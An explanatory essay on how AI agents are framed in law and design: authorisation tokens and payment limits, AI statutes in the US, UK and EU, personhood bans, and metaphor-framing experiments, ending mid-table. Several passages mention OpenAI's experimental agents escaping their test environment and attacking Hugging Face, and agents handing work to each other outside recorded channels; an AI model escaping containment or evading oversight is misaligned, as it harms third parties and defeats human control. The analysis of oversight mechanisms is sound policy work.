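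Singapore released voluntary guidance specifically for agents, the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, on 22 January 2026. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) described it as the only formal framework of its kind at the time. The framework defines agentic AI by what the software does, as "systems that can plan across multiple steps to achieve specified objectives", but acknowledges that there is no consensus on what an agent is. It asks organisations to limit risks before deployment, make humans "meaningfully accountable", add technical controls and help users act responsibly. It also asks that people approve high-stakes or irreversible actions. This framework comes closest to avoiding metaphor, although accountability to a human overseer is a familiar idea from the workplace.

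### From a credential to a payment

Suppose a furniture maker wants an AI agent to pay suppliers' invoices of up to £5,000. Writing the limit into the agent's instructions is not enough, because a model can misread or disregard an instruction. The payment system has to enforce the limit itself. A typical arrangement works as follows:

1. The finance manager registers the agent in the company's directory and names herself as its owner.
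2. The company gives the agent a credential, such as a cryptographic key, with which it proves its identity to an authorisation server.
3. The server issues an access token, a small signed file that states what the holder may do. This one allows the agent to read invoices and pay approved suppliers up to £5,000 per invoice, and it expires after an hour.
4. The agent attaches the token to each payment request. The payment system checks the signature, the expiry time, the supplier and the amount.
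5. If the invoice exceeds £5,000 or the supplier's bank details have changed, the payment system holds the request until a named person approves it.
6. The system records the request, the token, any approval and the outcome in a log that the agent cannot alter.

Expiry matters because many systems check a token's signature without contacting the server that issued it. If the server issues a one-hour token at 10:00 and the finance manager withdraws the agent's permission at 10:05, the token may still work until 11:00. The company can shorten the token's lifetime or have the payment system check every request with the server. Checking every request is slower but lets the manager stop the agent at once.

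In February 2026, the cybersecurity centre of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on the identity and authorisation of software and AI agents. The centre proposed a project to show companies how to apply existing standards, including OAuth, which lets software use an account without the owner's password, and SPIFFE, which gives programs identities that other programs can verify. Its questions to the industry included how to keep an agent's permissions to a minimum when nobody can fully predict which actions its task will require, and how an agent can prove that it has authority to act for a particular person.

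The furniture maker can easily work out the minimum permissions its agent needs, because paying an invoice takes the same few steps every time. This would be much harder if the company asked an agent to "sort out our supplier problems". An agent with too few permissions would keep stopping to ask for approval, and the people answering might soon approve every request without reading it.

### One duplicate invoice, three identities

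A timber supplier sends the furniture maker an invoice for £4,800. A week later it sends the same invoice under a new reference number, and the agent pays both. Each payment is below £5,000, so nobody has to approve it. The identity the company gave the agent partly determines what the company can find out afterwards.

The quickest choice is a service account, which companies create for programs rather than people. The furniture maker already has one for its nightly payment software and lets the agent share it. The log then shows that the account paid £4,800 twice, and someone has to work out from the timestamps whether the agent or the older software did it.

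Sharing an account also hides who asked. Suppose a clerk may authorise payments of up to £1,000. If he tells the agent to pay the £4,800 invoice, the payment system checks only the shared account's £5,000 limit and pays. Computer scientists call a program in this position a "confused deputy", after a 1988 article by Norm Hardy. Hardy described a compiler on a commercial computer system that had permission to write to a protected directory so that it could record usage statistics. A user without that permission asked the compiler to save output under the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory, and it overwrote the billing records.

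A company can instead give the agent a staff-like identity, with its own directory entry, a responsible owner and permissions that end when the company retires it. Microsoft sells a system for this called Entra Agent ID. The log now records that the invoice agent made both payments, and the finance manager, as its owner, has to explain why the agent had no check for duplicates. But the clerk can still get his £4,800 payment, because the payment system checks only the agent's limit.

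A token that names both the agent and the person it acts for closes this gap, because the payment system can then apply the lower of their two limits. If the clerk starts the run, the clerk's £1,000 limit applies instead of the agent's £5,000 limit, and the invoice needs approval from someone more senior. If the finance manager, who may approve £10,000, starts it, the agent's £5,000 limit applies and both payments go through.

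| Design | Who approved the payments | What the log shows | Who has to explain the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | The finance manager, when she set the limit | The account, amounts and times | Whoever manages the account, after finding out which program paid |
| Identity of its own | The finance manager, when she set the limit | The agent, amounts and times | The agent's owner |
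| Token on a person's behalf | The finance manager, when she set the limit and started the run | The person, the agent, the permission and its expiry | The person who started the run, together with the agent's owner |

The token's extra detail can mislead, because it shows that the finance manager started the run but not whether she looked at either invoice. If she had a junior colleague with a high enough limit start it instead, the log would contain the name of someone who had no part in designing the agent and no practical chance of noticing the duplicate. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in that position a "moral crumple zone", because he absorbs the blame for a system he barely controlled. A token also suits the agent's overnight work poorly when nobody has requested it. A company might therefore use the agent's own identity for scheduled runs and a token for requests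 from staff.

The supplier has no reason to care which design the furniture maker chose. Under all three designs, the furniture maker made the payments, and the law on mistaken payments normally lets it recover the second £4,800. The design affects how quickly the furniture maker finds the cause and which employee has to account for it.

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current protocols can prove that an agent had technical authorisation, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted its authority. For example, an employee might issue a valid token without having the authority to set up a payment agent. They propose an independent registry that ties each AI agent to an identified legal person, with digital legal instruments that software checks each time the agent acts. For an agent that works inside one company, the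 owner's name in the directory and the company's spending rules serve much of the same purpose. A registry is more useful when an unknown company's agent tries to place an order.

Unlike in any of these designs, a brokerage that adopted all of FINRA's latest suggestions would let its agent read the invoice, match it to the order and prepare the payment, but a person would have to release the money from a system the agent cannot reach. That person might well have noticed two identical amounts to the same supplier, although a simple automatic check for duplicates would probably be more reliable.

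### When one agent gives work to another

The invoice agent may need help, for instance from a second agent that compares bank details with the supplier's records. The helper needs to read one supplier's record for a few minutes and doesn't need to pay anyone. The safest rule is that an agent can pass on some of its permissions but never more than it has. In 2014, Google researchers described a type of credential called a macaroon that supports this rule. Any holder can add restrictions before passing it on, but nobody can remove those that an earlier holder added.

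Spending limits need more care because copying a limit multiplies the total that agents can spend. If the invoice agent has a daily budget of £50,000 and gives each of five helpers a token with the same budget, the helpers can together spend £250,000 a day without any of them exceeding its limit. The payment system has to keep a single running total for the whole group.

The OAuth token exchange standard, published in 2020, allows a token to record a chain of delegation. The token in this example could show that the checking agent is acting for the finance manager and received the work through the invoice agent. Under the standard, a system deciding whether to allow a request must consider only the person and the current actor. Earlier links in the chain are there for information, and an auditor can follow them later. The standard does not by itself limit how many times agents can pass work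 on, so the company has to set its own limit.

Such a chain also omits any handover that doesn't go through the authorisation server. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents assigned work to each other on a message board, and no token would have recorded those assignments.

An AI agent cannot answer for its helpers as a human legal agent would, so the company has to decide beforehand whether the agent may recruit helpers, and from where. Blycha and colleagues raise the related problem of two agents of the same company acting in conflict. Permissions do not solve this, so someone has to decide in advance which agent prevails. Naming an owner for each agent does little to help if the two owners also disagree.

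### Duties that people cannot hand over

Lawyers call a duty non-delegable when someone may hand over the work but not the responsibility for it. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), a ten-year-old girl suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson provided by independent contractors. The UK Supreme Court held that the education authority would be liable if the contractors had been careless, even though the authority itself had not been. The court reasoned that the authority had taken charge of a vulnerable child and then entrusted to others a task that was part of its own duty to her.

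The same reasoning would apply if a school used an AI agent to watch the pool, except that software cannot be careless in law. A court would have to decide whether the authority had given the child the care it owed her, which is easier than deciding what a reasonable AI agent would have done. *Woodland* concerns a narrow class of relationships, though, and a furniture maker, for example, owes its timber supplier no comparable duty.

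Other rules reserve the decision itself for a human. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, police may not make a decision that harms someone's legal position "based solely on the output" of a system that identifies people from recorded images. The same article requires "natural persons" to carry out oversight, so a deployer can use a second AI agent to help monitor the first but cannot appoint it as the overseer. The bar association's opinion similarly warns lawyers not to "abdicate their responsibilities" by relying only on AI for work that calls for professional judgment.

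No general rule requires a human to pay an invoice. But if the furniture maker has shares listed in the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires its chief executive and chief financial officer to certify its financial reports personally and to state that they have evaluated its controls. They may rely on staff and software to prepare those statements, but they cannot let the agent sign them. They would also find it hard to vouch for payment controls if the logs did not record which program made each payment.

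### Does the framing drive the design?

Regulators that use different metaphors for AI have settled on largely similar controls, which suggests that the metaphor does not determine them. The EU described a product, FINRA combined the metaphors of a tool, an employee and a legal agent, and Singapore described software that pursues goals. All three arrived at human oversight, records or tracking of what the system does, and ways to restrict or stop it.

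Engineers had proposed limited permissions much earlier, without comparing programs to people. In 1975, the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle that every program and every user should operate with the "least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They applied the rule to both people and software because either can make a mistake, and fewer privileges limit the damage. They also recommended mechanisms that need two keys to open, the same idea as requiring a second approver for large payments. Long before 1975, accountants were already having one person approve a payment and another make it.

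Security engineering has its own metaphors. Hardy called a compiler a "deputy", and the OAuth standard describes delegation with the phrase "in a sense, A is an agent for B". But deleting that phrase would not change the token. The standard separates delegation from impersonation because a system must distinguish the software from the user to record which of them acted, and that reason holds whether or not anyone thinks of the software as an agent.

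Two law firms' readings of FINRA's December 2025 report suggest that a firm should base its controls on what the software can do, whatever it is called. Baker Donelson's *FINRA’s GenAI playbook* emphasises that a firm's obligations apply whether a human, ordinary software or an AI tool performs the task. Snell & Wilmer's *FINRA’s 2026 oversight report signals a supervisory reckoning for autonomous AI* argues that obligations "shift materially" once a system can act as well as generate content. These readings are compatible. The legal duty to supervise stays the same, but a firm needs stronger controls to meet it when the software can move money.

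The framings correspond to differences in who has to act. The AI Act requires developers, before selling a system, to build in a way to stop it, as product law would. The bar association's opinion contains no similar requirement and calls for policies and training. But the EU and the bar association might each have written much the same rule without the metaphors. The bar association writes model rules for lawyers and has no power over software companies, while the EU already had a large body of product-safety law and officials who knew how to use it.

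The case for the influence of framing is stronger when companies copy a control from staff to software without asking why it worked. A clerk with a limit of £5,000 per invoice who handles 40 invoices a day can pay out at most £200,000 a day, while an agent with the same limit that handles 4,000 can pay out £20 million. The clerk's slowness was an unwritten part of the control, and a manager who thinks of the agent as a new clerk may forget to replace it with a daily limit. Researchers have tested whether the label "AI employee" affects how people judge an agent's work. The payment system applies whatever limit the manager enters, so the label could affect payments only by influencing the limit she chooses.

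## How statutes name AI and whom they make responsible

Legislators have less freedom with metaphors than managers do, because the noun they choose for AI may already have rules attached to it elsewhere in the law. A manager can think of an AI agent as a new clerk and still give it a sensible payment limit. A statute's verbs can matter too. A clause about harm that "the system decided to cause" draws attention away from the company running the system, while one about harm that "the company failed to prevent" draws attention to the company.

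One can test how much a statute's term for AI matters by changing the term and keeping the duties. Suppose a statute requires shops to refund customers misled by a "digital employee". If the drafters write "chatbot" instead, the same shops owe the same refunds. But if they leave "digital employee" undefined, a shop could argue that the employee acted outside the scope of its job, a defense that the word "chatbot" does not suggest.

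### The AI LEAD Act's "covered product"

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill by Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, would create a federal right to sue over harm caused by AI. It defines a "covered product" as an AI system, which would settle the old dispute over whether software is a product, at least for claims under the bill. A press release from Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, lists this classification among the bill's main effects.

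The bill's findings describe AI systems as products that "shift decision-making power and responsibility away from humans", and its definition covers software capable of "making" decisions. The liability sections put responsibility back on the developer. A developer would be liable for carelessness in designing the system or warning about it, and for breaking an express promise about it. It would also be liable, even without proof of carelessness, for selling the system in an unreasonably dangerous condition. "Design" includes training, testing and any "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer would gain little by arguing that nobody designed the harmful behaviour. Claimants could also recover for financial and reputational injury, which product liability usually excludes.

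Suppose a hotel's AI booking assistant falsely tells guests that another guest is a thief. The accused guest could sue the developer. If the developer was in the case and able to pay, the court would have to release the hotel on request, unless the hotel had substantially modified the assistant or intentionally misused it. If the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the hotel could be liable in its place. Under the employer's rule, the hotel would be the obvious defendant.

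Changing "covered product" to "covered system" would make little difference to this case, because the bill defines the term and lists what a claimant must prove. Courts might rely less on product liability precedents to fill gaps, such as what makes a design unreasonable. But the duties would still be framed in product terms. Strict liability requires a defect "at the time of sale or distribution", and a claimant alleging a bad design normally has to show that a reasonable alternative existed at that time.

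The bill would apply to new lawsuits over past harm, but these conditions would still be a problem for Hugging Face, because OpenAI had not sold or distributed the experimental models that attacked it. Hugging Face might not be able to sue at all. The bill gives that right to individuals, classes of individuals and attorneys general without mentioning companies, although its section headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer".

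PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) lists the bill as still in committee. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

Hawley announced a different liability bill on 29 September 2026 but had not introduced it when Roll Call described it two days later. The bill would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. It would also make clear that the criminal penalties for hacking apply to AI companies and to users who deploy an AI agent to commit crimes.

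Hawley calls AI a product in support of both bills, but the new proposal requires recklessness, which is harder to prove than the carelessness that would be enough under the 2025 bill. The new proposal would also expose users more, since the earlier bill mostly protects a deployer who neither alters the system nor misuses it on purpose. An announcement is less precise than a bill, so the final wording may narrow these differences. Still, Hawley could evidently call AI a product and choose both the standard of fault and the defendant.

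### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's AB 316, now law, doesn't compare AI to anything. It defines AI as a system that "varies in its level of autonomy", so it accepts that AI can be autonomous, but it bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" the AI from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm".

The tool metaphor appears instead in the explanation of the law. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), which analyses an earlier version of the bill, describes the principle as human responsibility however autonomous "the tools they use" are. The law removed the defence of blaming the AI, though the committee knew of no defendant who had won with it. The committee's example was Air Canada, which had tried a similar defence in Canada and lost.

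Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that courts would use the bill to exclude all evidence about an AI system's behaviour. The final text, in Public.Law's copy of *Civil Code section 1714.46*, addresses this objection by still allowing defendants to present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. Claimants still have to prove every element of their case, so the law firm Baker Botts overstates the change when it writes that accountability "shifts" to those who built, modified or deployed the AI.

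A company can no longer argue in California that its AI agent acted by itself, but it can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. A competent lawyer will rephrase the first argument as the second. The drawback for the company is that the claimant can then ask for test results and incident reports that show what the company knew.

The law would be pointless if it said "hammer" instead of "artificial intelligence", because nobody claims that a hammer acted autonomously. With "employee" in its place, the law would abolish much of the frolic rule, which releases an employer when an employee pursues his own purposes. The law may also limit that defense for AI agents. A company that compares its agent to an employee and pleads that it was on a frolic comes close to making the forbidden argument that the AI acted autonomously, and a court could reasonably reject the plea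 for that reason.

### Google's driver without feet

In November 2015, Google asked the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, how its standards applied to a car with no steering wheel or pedals. The regulations defined a driver as whoever sat "immediately behind the steering control system". Google suggested that the regulator could treat the term "driver" as meaningless for this car, apply it to the car's computer, or treat the front left seat as the driver's position whether or not the person sitting there could control anything.

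NHTSA (2016) identified the computer as the driver, reasoning that if no occupant could drive the car, the driver was "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving". Fortune (2016) called the decision a major step towards approval for autonomous vehicles.

Google gained less than this suggests. One standard required the driver to operate the brakes with "a foot control". The regulator accepted the computer as the driver for this purpose but noted that it had no feet or hands, so Google's car still broke the rule. The company would need an exemption or a new rule. Another standard required certain warning lights to be visible to the driver. The computer could count as the driver here too, but the regulator had no test for whether a light was "visible to" a computer.

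Calling the computer a "control system" instead of a driver would not have solved the problem, because the brake rule was written for drivers with human bodies. Calling it a driver did not shift any responsibility to the computer, because American carmakers are responsible for safety defects and for certifying that their vehicles meet the safety standards, whatever counts as the driver.

The letter applied only to the design Google had described, and the regulator reserved the right to revoke it. In 2022, the regulator amended its crash-protection standards to account for vehicles without manual driving controls. Amending a rule takes longer than reinterpreting one word in it, but it can change the parts that don't depend on that word.

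### A vehicle that "commits" an infraction

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* divides the human driver's responsibilities among new roles. Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company or other person with general responsibility for keeping it safe and legal. On journeys without anyone ready to take control, a licensed operator must detect and respond to problems. Both the entity and the operator must be of good repute and have enough money.

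Part 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* calls a person who sits at the controls while the car drives itself the "user-in-charge". If the car exceeds the speed limit, the user-in-charge commits no offence, because she is not responsible for how it drives. She does commit one if she is drunk, since her immunity does not cover her own condition, or if the car uses a toll road and nobody pays. If the car tells her to take over and she is still asleep when the warning period ends, she normally loses her immunity for what happens next.

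The company behind a car can be fined if the car speeds. The Act describes the car as if it were a person, saying that a vehicle "commits a traffic infraction" if it does something that would be an offence "were an individual in control of it". This is the same kind of legal fiction as the fictional approach to AI agents. The Act also requires the assumption that "nothing can be proved about the mental state" of the imaginary driver. Speeding therefore counts as an infraction, because it is an offence whatever the driver intended, but an offence that requires a guilty mind does not.

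The verb matters little. If the Act described an infraction as "occurring" while the car drove itself, the regulator could still fine the same company for the same conduct. The name "user-in-charge" matters more. Road traffic law imposes many duties on a "driver", and if Parliament had used only that word for Priya, it would have had to qualify it repeatedly. The Act still treats her as the driver for every purpose her immunity does not cover.

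Parliament could write a similar rule for AI agents that enter other people's computers, but it could not simply copy the definition. Britain's main hacking offence, in the Computer Misuse Act 1990, requires intent and knowledge that the access is unauthorised. If the agent's acts were judged as those of an imaginary human hacker, and nothing could be proved about that hacker's mind, the agent would never commit the infraction. Parliament would have to define a forbidden act, such as using credentials that their owner had not issued to the agent, and name the company liable for it.

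The 2024 Act deals mainly with regulation and crime. A 2018 Act covers compensation for crashes and makes the vehicle's insurer pay first. Carrilho reports that the government aims to fully implement the 2024 Act in 2027, so the division of roles has not yet been tested by a serious accident.

### An AI "practitioner"

Under American law, many drugs require a prescription from a "practitioner licensed by law to administer such drug". The single operative clause in AGORA's copy of the *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (2025) would extend this phrase to AI. The AI would qualify only if a state statute authorised it to prescribe the drug and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved, cleared or authorised the software. The FDA would mostly use its medical device procedures, so pharmacists would treat the software as a practitioner while the FDA regulated it as a device.

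The clause would allow AI to prescribe drugs as a doctor does, but it would not settle who owes the patient a doctor's duties. A human doctor owes the patient reasonable care, usually has insurance and can lose her licence. If an AI prescribed penicillin to a patient whose records showed an allergy, the bill would not determine whether the developer, the clinic or anyone else was responsible. Defining AI as a "practitioner" would not automatically bring it under the law of medical negligence, because the new definition applies only within one subsection of a drug statute.

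The patient might also find it hard to sue the developer. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that the FDA's most demanding form of device approval blocks most state-law claims that the device was unsafe. If that rule applied to an AI prescriber, the patient could have no doctor to sue and few claims against the developer. A developer whose software was cleared through the FDA's simpler process would probably have less protection.

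The drafters could grant the same permission by letting pharmacists fill prescriptions "issued by approved software". Readers would then be less likely to assume that somebody owed a practitioner's duties, and a legislator might ask who should owe them. PolicySoup's *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (2025) lists the bill as being in a House committee, and it too will lapse when the current Congress ends.

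### Electronic persons in Europe

In its 2017 resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, the European Parliament reasoned that the more autonomous robots become, the less they are "simple tools in the hands of other actors". It asked the European Commission to consider several legal solutions, including eventually giving the most sophisticated robots the status of "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

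That was one option among six in a non-binding resolution. The resolution also stated that, for the time being, "the responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot". It suggested defining a smart robot as something with at least minor physical support, so software-only AI agents would probably not have qualified.

Most of the other options were financial, including compulsory insurance, compensation funds, and a public registration number linking each robot to its fund. These arrangements could compensate an injured person without making the robot a legal person. A separate option protected humans by limiting the liability of a manufacturer, programmer, owner or user who contributed to a fund. If the Parliament had replaced "electronic person" with "insured robot" and kept the financial arrangements, a victim would have received much the same compensation.

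More than 150 experts opposed electronic personhood in an open letter to the Commission in 2018. The following year, an expert group appointed by the Commission concluded that the law could attribute harm from autonomous systems to existing people and organisations. The Parliament changed its position in October 2020, when it said in another resolution on liability that AI systems did not need legal personality. The EU then brought software under its new product liability directive, which places responsibility on manufacturers.

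### American laws against AI personhood

Idaho ruled out AI personhood in 2022. The statute in Idaho Pressbooks' *Idaho Legislation* provides that AI, "environmental elements", nonhuman animals and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood", while preserving the status of existing corporations. Utah's 2024 law specifically binds governmental entities, which "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" AI and various other things. Neither provision imposes a duty on the companies that build or use AI.

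North Dakota passed a similar law in 2023. Tennessee followed in 2026 with a definition of legal personhood that excludes AI, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026). Oklahoma's House approved its own bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, and JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) reported that it was still advancing in April. Such laws prevent a state court from recognising AI personhood unless a later legislature repeals them. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) therefore goes too far in objecting that they close the question permanently.

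The survey *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counts bills in twelve states and finds three main motives: religious belief, child safety and keeping humans accountable for harm. Cody Maynard, who sponsored Oklahoma's bill, called AI "a man-made tool" that should have no more rights than a hammer, as quoted in SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood*. This tool metaphor supports denying AI rights, but it doesn't identify who should pay when AI does something its user never asked for.

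AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* describes newer bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin that call AI systems "non-sentient entities" and deny that they have consciousness. The bills also forbid AI to own property, hold corporate office or bear responsibility for harm. These prohibitions would all still apply if the bills said "software" instead of "non-sentient entities". Legislators could therefore drop the claim about consciousness and avoid deciding a question on which experts disagree.

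### Would personhood let companies escape?

The main accountability argument against AI personhood is that companies would use it to avoid responsibility. According to *Beyond Tools and Persons* (Ning and Ding, 2026), Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argue that personhood could allow "responsibility laundering", in which people use an autonomous system to shield themselves from responsibility. A California legislative committee quoted a similar warning when it considered AB 316.

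*Can AI be conscious in Ohio* replies that the law can already hold several parties responsible for the same harm, so a ban on suing AI does not make companies more accountable. The reply is right about the effect of personhood by itself. A courier firm is a legal person and pays for its driver's carelessness, but the driver remains liable too, so making the company a person added a defendant. Company law does protect shareholders, but through a separate rule that limits their losses to what they have invested.

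A legislature could likewise let people sue an AI agent without releasing its developer or deployer from liability. The danger is that it would also grant them limited liability, as company law usually does for shareholders, and companies would have good reason to lobby for this. If the agent had no money, victims would then be worse off than if they could not sue it at all.

Kaste (2026) reports in *Several states considering ban on legal personhood for AI* that some scholars think the law may need to act against AI itself. *How to Count AIs* supports this on practical grounds, arguing that penalties on owners will sometimes fail to prevent harm because AI agents already make many decisions that no human reviews. The paper therefore proposes the Algorithmic Corporation, or A-corp, a company that humans own and AI agents run.

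An A-corp could hold property, make contracts and be a party to lawsuits. Its owner would give an AI manager a secure digital certificate, and the company's acts would be legally valid only if they carried that certificate. The manager could pass limited permissions to other AI agents. Because the manager would need the company's money and computing power to pursue its goals, it would have a reason to avoid damages and to keep careless or disloyal agents away from the company's assets.

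This theory assumes that AI agents respond to the loss of resources. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no assets to lose, so their behaviour is little evidence for or against it. The proposal also makes human owners potentially responsible only if they "could reasonably have averted AI harm". Suppose OpenAI had run its agents through an A-corp with $10,000. Hugging Face could have collected that sum, but to get more it would have had to show that OpenAI could reasonably have prevented the attack. Under the employer's rule, it would not have to show that. A legislature that adopted A-corps would need to require enough capital or insurance to cover the likely harm.

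The personhood bans might not stop an A-corp, because its owner could argue that the company is the legal person and the AI only manages it. The newer bills that bar AI from corporate office would be a clearer obstacle. Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, already requires directors to be natural persons. Supporters would probably alarm fewer legislators if they described an A-corp as "a company that lets software manage its accounts", although the software would have the same powers.

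Ning and Ding would replace the choice between tool and person with new categories based on an AI's computing, physical, social and thinking abilities. "Confined Actors" would face strict product rules, systems that form relationships with people would carry duties of care, and the most deeply integrated systems would receive limited personhood. The scheme gives priority to social ties with humans. OpenAI's agents had few such ties, so they would probably have been classed as Confined Actors even though they had escaped their test environment. A court that relied on the name could underestimate the danger.

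### From "artificial intelligence" to "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026, President Trump issued an executive order telling federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) that the order did not change the legal definition. Software that counted as AI under a federal statute before the order still counted afterwards, whether it forecast sales or broke into computers. Existing duties stayed in place, and nobody gained a new duty or defence.

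On the same day, AI executives signed a set of voluntary commitments at the White House. Roll Call quotes the line "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" and reports that Trump called the document "morally binding". Few of the statutes and bills are as clear about who is responsible, but the commitments create no right to compensation. A company that broke them might still face a claim that it had misled the public, like the one California has brought against OpenAI.

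The new name could complicate later laws that restrict "superintelligence", a term AI researchers normally use for systems far more capable than any human. If a legislature did not define the term, a court looking for its ordinary meaning would find that federal agencies apply almost the same term to every kind of AI. A company could then argue that the restriction was too vague to enforce, or that the legislature could not have meant to restrict so much ordinary software. Defining the term in the statute would avoid that dispute.

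## Experiments on how framing changes judgment

People may react differently to an AI agent called a "tool" than to one called an "employee", even if a statute defines the agent precisely. Psychologists measure such reactions by giving randomly assigned groups the same facts under different descriptions. If the groups are large enough and their answers differ, the description is the likely cause.

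### Crime as a beast or a virus

*Metaphors We Think With* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011) reports the best-known experiment of this kind, in which 485 students at two Californian universities suggested how the fictional city of Addison should reduce crime. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half that it was a virus infecting it. Both groups saw the same crime figures. Among students who read about a beast, 74% proposed enforcement, such as more police or harsher sentences, compared with 56% of those who read about a virus. The others mostly proposed social reforms, such as better schools. Only 3% said the metaphor had influenced them, while most pointed to the statistics.

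In later experiments, the researchers recruited people online and changed a single word in the report they read. When the report called crime "a beast", 71% proposed enforcement, compared with 54% when it called crime "a virus". Merely thinking about the word had no such effect. When people supplied a synonym for one of the words and then read a report without either metaphor, 64% of those given "beast" and 65% of those given "virus" proposed enforcement.

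The metaphor's position also seemed to matter. Thibodeau and Boroditsky asked people which part of the problem they would investigate before advising the city. When the metaphor appeared in the first sentence, 40% of the "beast" readers chose the police or prisons, compared with 22% of the "virus" readers. When it appeared in the last sentence, the researchers found no effect. They concluded that a metaphor works by changing how people interpret the facts that follow it. The opening findings of a bill could therefore be influential, though a legislator may study a bill for weeks and these volunteers spent about five minutes on the task.

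### The dispute over the crime experiments

Thibodeau and Boroditsky reported in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013) that the effect persisted when people chose from a list of policies. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers doubted this in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014). The original experiments had no neutral version, so nobody could tell whether "beast" made people favour enforcement or "virus" made them favour reform. The text also contained other metaphors, such as the city's weakened "defense systems", which might have reinforced the "beast" or "virus" metaphor.

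Steen and his co-authors added a version that called crime "a problem" and removed the supporting metaphors from some of the texts. They ran one experiment in the Netherlands with 253 people and three in the United States with 259, 252 and 1,026. Each person ranked five policies, and the researchers counted how many of the top two involved enforcement. In the largest experiment, the average count was 1.10 for "problem", 1.05 for "beast" and 1.09 for "virus". None of the four experiments showed a framing effect. In the two experiments that also asked for people's views beforehand, reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, whichever version they read.

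In *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) replied that one of the five policies, neighbourhood watch programmes, was in the wrong category. Both teams had counted it as enforcement. On a scale from 0 for reform to 100 for enforcement, people had given it an average of 59 in earlier ratings but only 37 in 2014. Thibodeau and Boroditsky moved it to the reform category and combined part of Steen's largest experiment with a new one of their own. Enforcement was then the first choice of 34.0% of "beast" readers and 29.6% of "virus" readers. The new ratings were a good reason for the change, but the result depended on it, because "virus" readers appeared to favour enforcement more under the old classification.

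A further experiment avoided the problem by offering 521 people only two policies, police patrols and school reform. Patrols were chosen by 61.0% of those who read "beast" and 53.4% of those who read "virus". Thibodeau and Boroditsky called the effect statistically significant because clearly more than half of all answers matched the metaphor. Comparing the two groups directly gives weaker evidence. If the metaphor made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about 8% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold.

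The effect also looks smaller than it did at first. In 2011, Thibodeau and Boroditsky wrote that the metaphor could divide people more than party politics did. In the two-policy experiment, Republicans and Democrats differed by 22 percentage points, while the two metaphor groups differed by less than eight.

*Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) combined the results of 91 experiments, which had 34,783 participants in total. Each experiment compared a metaphorical political message with a non-metaphorical one, so the original crime experiments did not qualify. The average effect was 0.11 standard deviations. Researchers conventionally call an effect of 0.2 small. With an effect of 0.11, a person who read the metaphor would lean further towards its message than a person who did not about 53 times in 100, compared with 50 if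 the metaphor had no effect.

Metaphorical words alone had an average effect of only 0.04, compared with 0.22 for metaphorical concepts. For example, a news article that focuses on who is ahead uses the concept of an election as a game, even if it contains no sporting vocabulary. It also gives readers different information than an article about the candidates' policies would, which may explain part of the larger effect. Giving an AI agent a name, a job title and a manager is closer to this kind of framing than to a single metaphor in a sentence.

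Brugman and colleagues found no significant effect on what people intended to do, although only ten of the experiments measured this. They also found that smaller experiments tended to report larger effects. This can happen when researchers leave disappointing results unpublished, so the true average effect may be smaller.

### ALEX-3, the AI employee

The most relevant experiment for AI agents tested managers who review other people's work. Emma Wiles of Boston University ran it with three researchers from the BCG Henderson Institute, Boston Consulting Group's think tank. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) first surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance. Of these, 31% said their leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their company listed AI agents on its organisation chart or a similar chart of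 who does what.

About a week later, 857 of them returned for the experiment. They had 20 minutes to check up to five documents that contained deliberate errors. Human resources managers received job descriptions and finance managers received budgets. The researchers told one group that they had used an AI tool to draft the documents. They told a second group that the author was ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them, and a third that it was Alex, a human employee who reported to them. The documents were the same for all three groups.

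The researchers scored each review from 0 to 1 using F1, which combines the share of errors the manager caught with the share of the manager's corrections that were justified, so flagging every line would not earn a high score. Managers could then ask for someone else to check the documents too. Those who asked gained three reward tickets if they had caught fewer than half the errors and lost three if they had caught more. Finally, each manager divided responsibility for the documents among themselves, their team, their company's leaders and the AI system.

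Across all the managers, the "AI employee" label had no statistically significant effect on any of the main outcomes. But it did affect managers whose companies already had AI agents on the chart. The table gives the results under the "AI tool" label and the change when the label was "AI employee".

| Outcome | AI on chart: "tool" | AI on chart: change | No AI on chart: "tool" | No AI on chart: change |
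|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review score | 0.44 | −0.069 | 0.49 | +0.015 |
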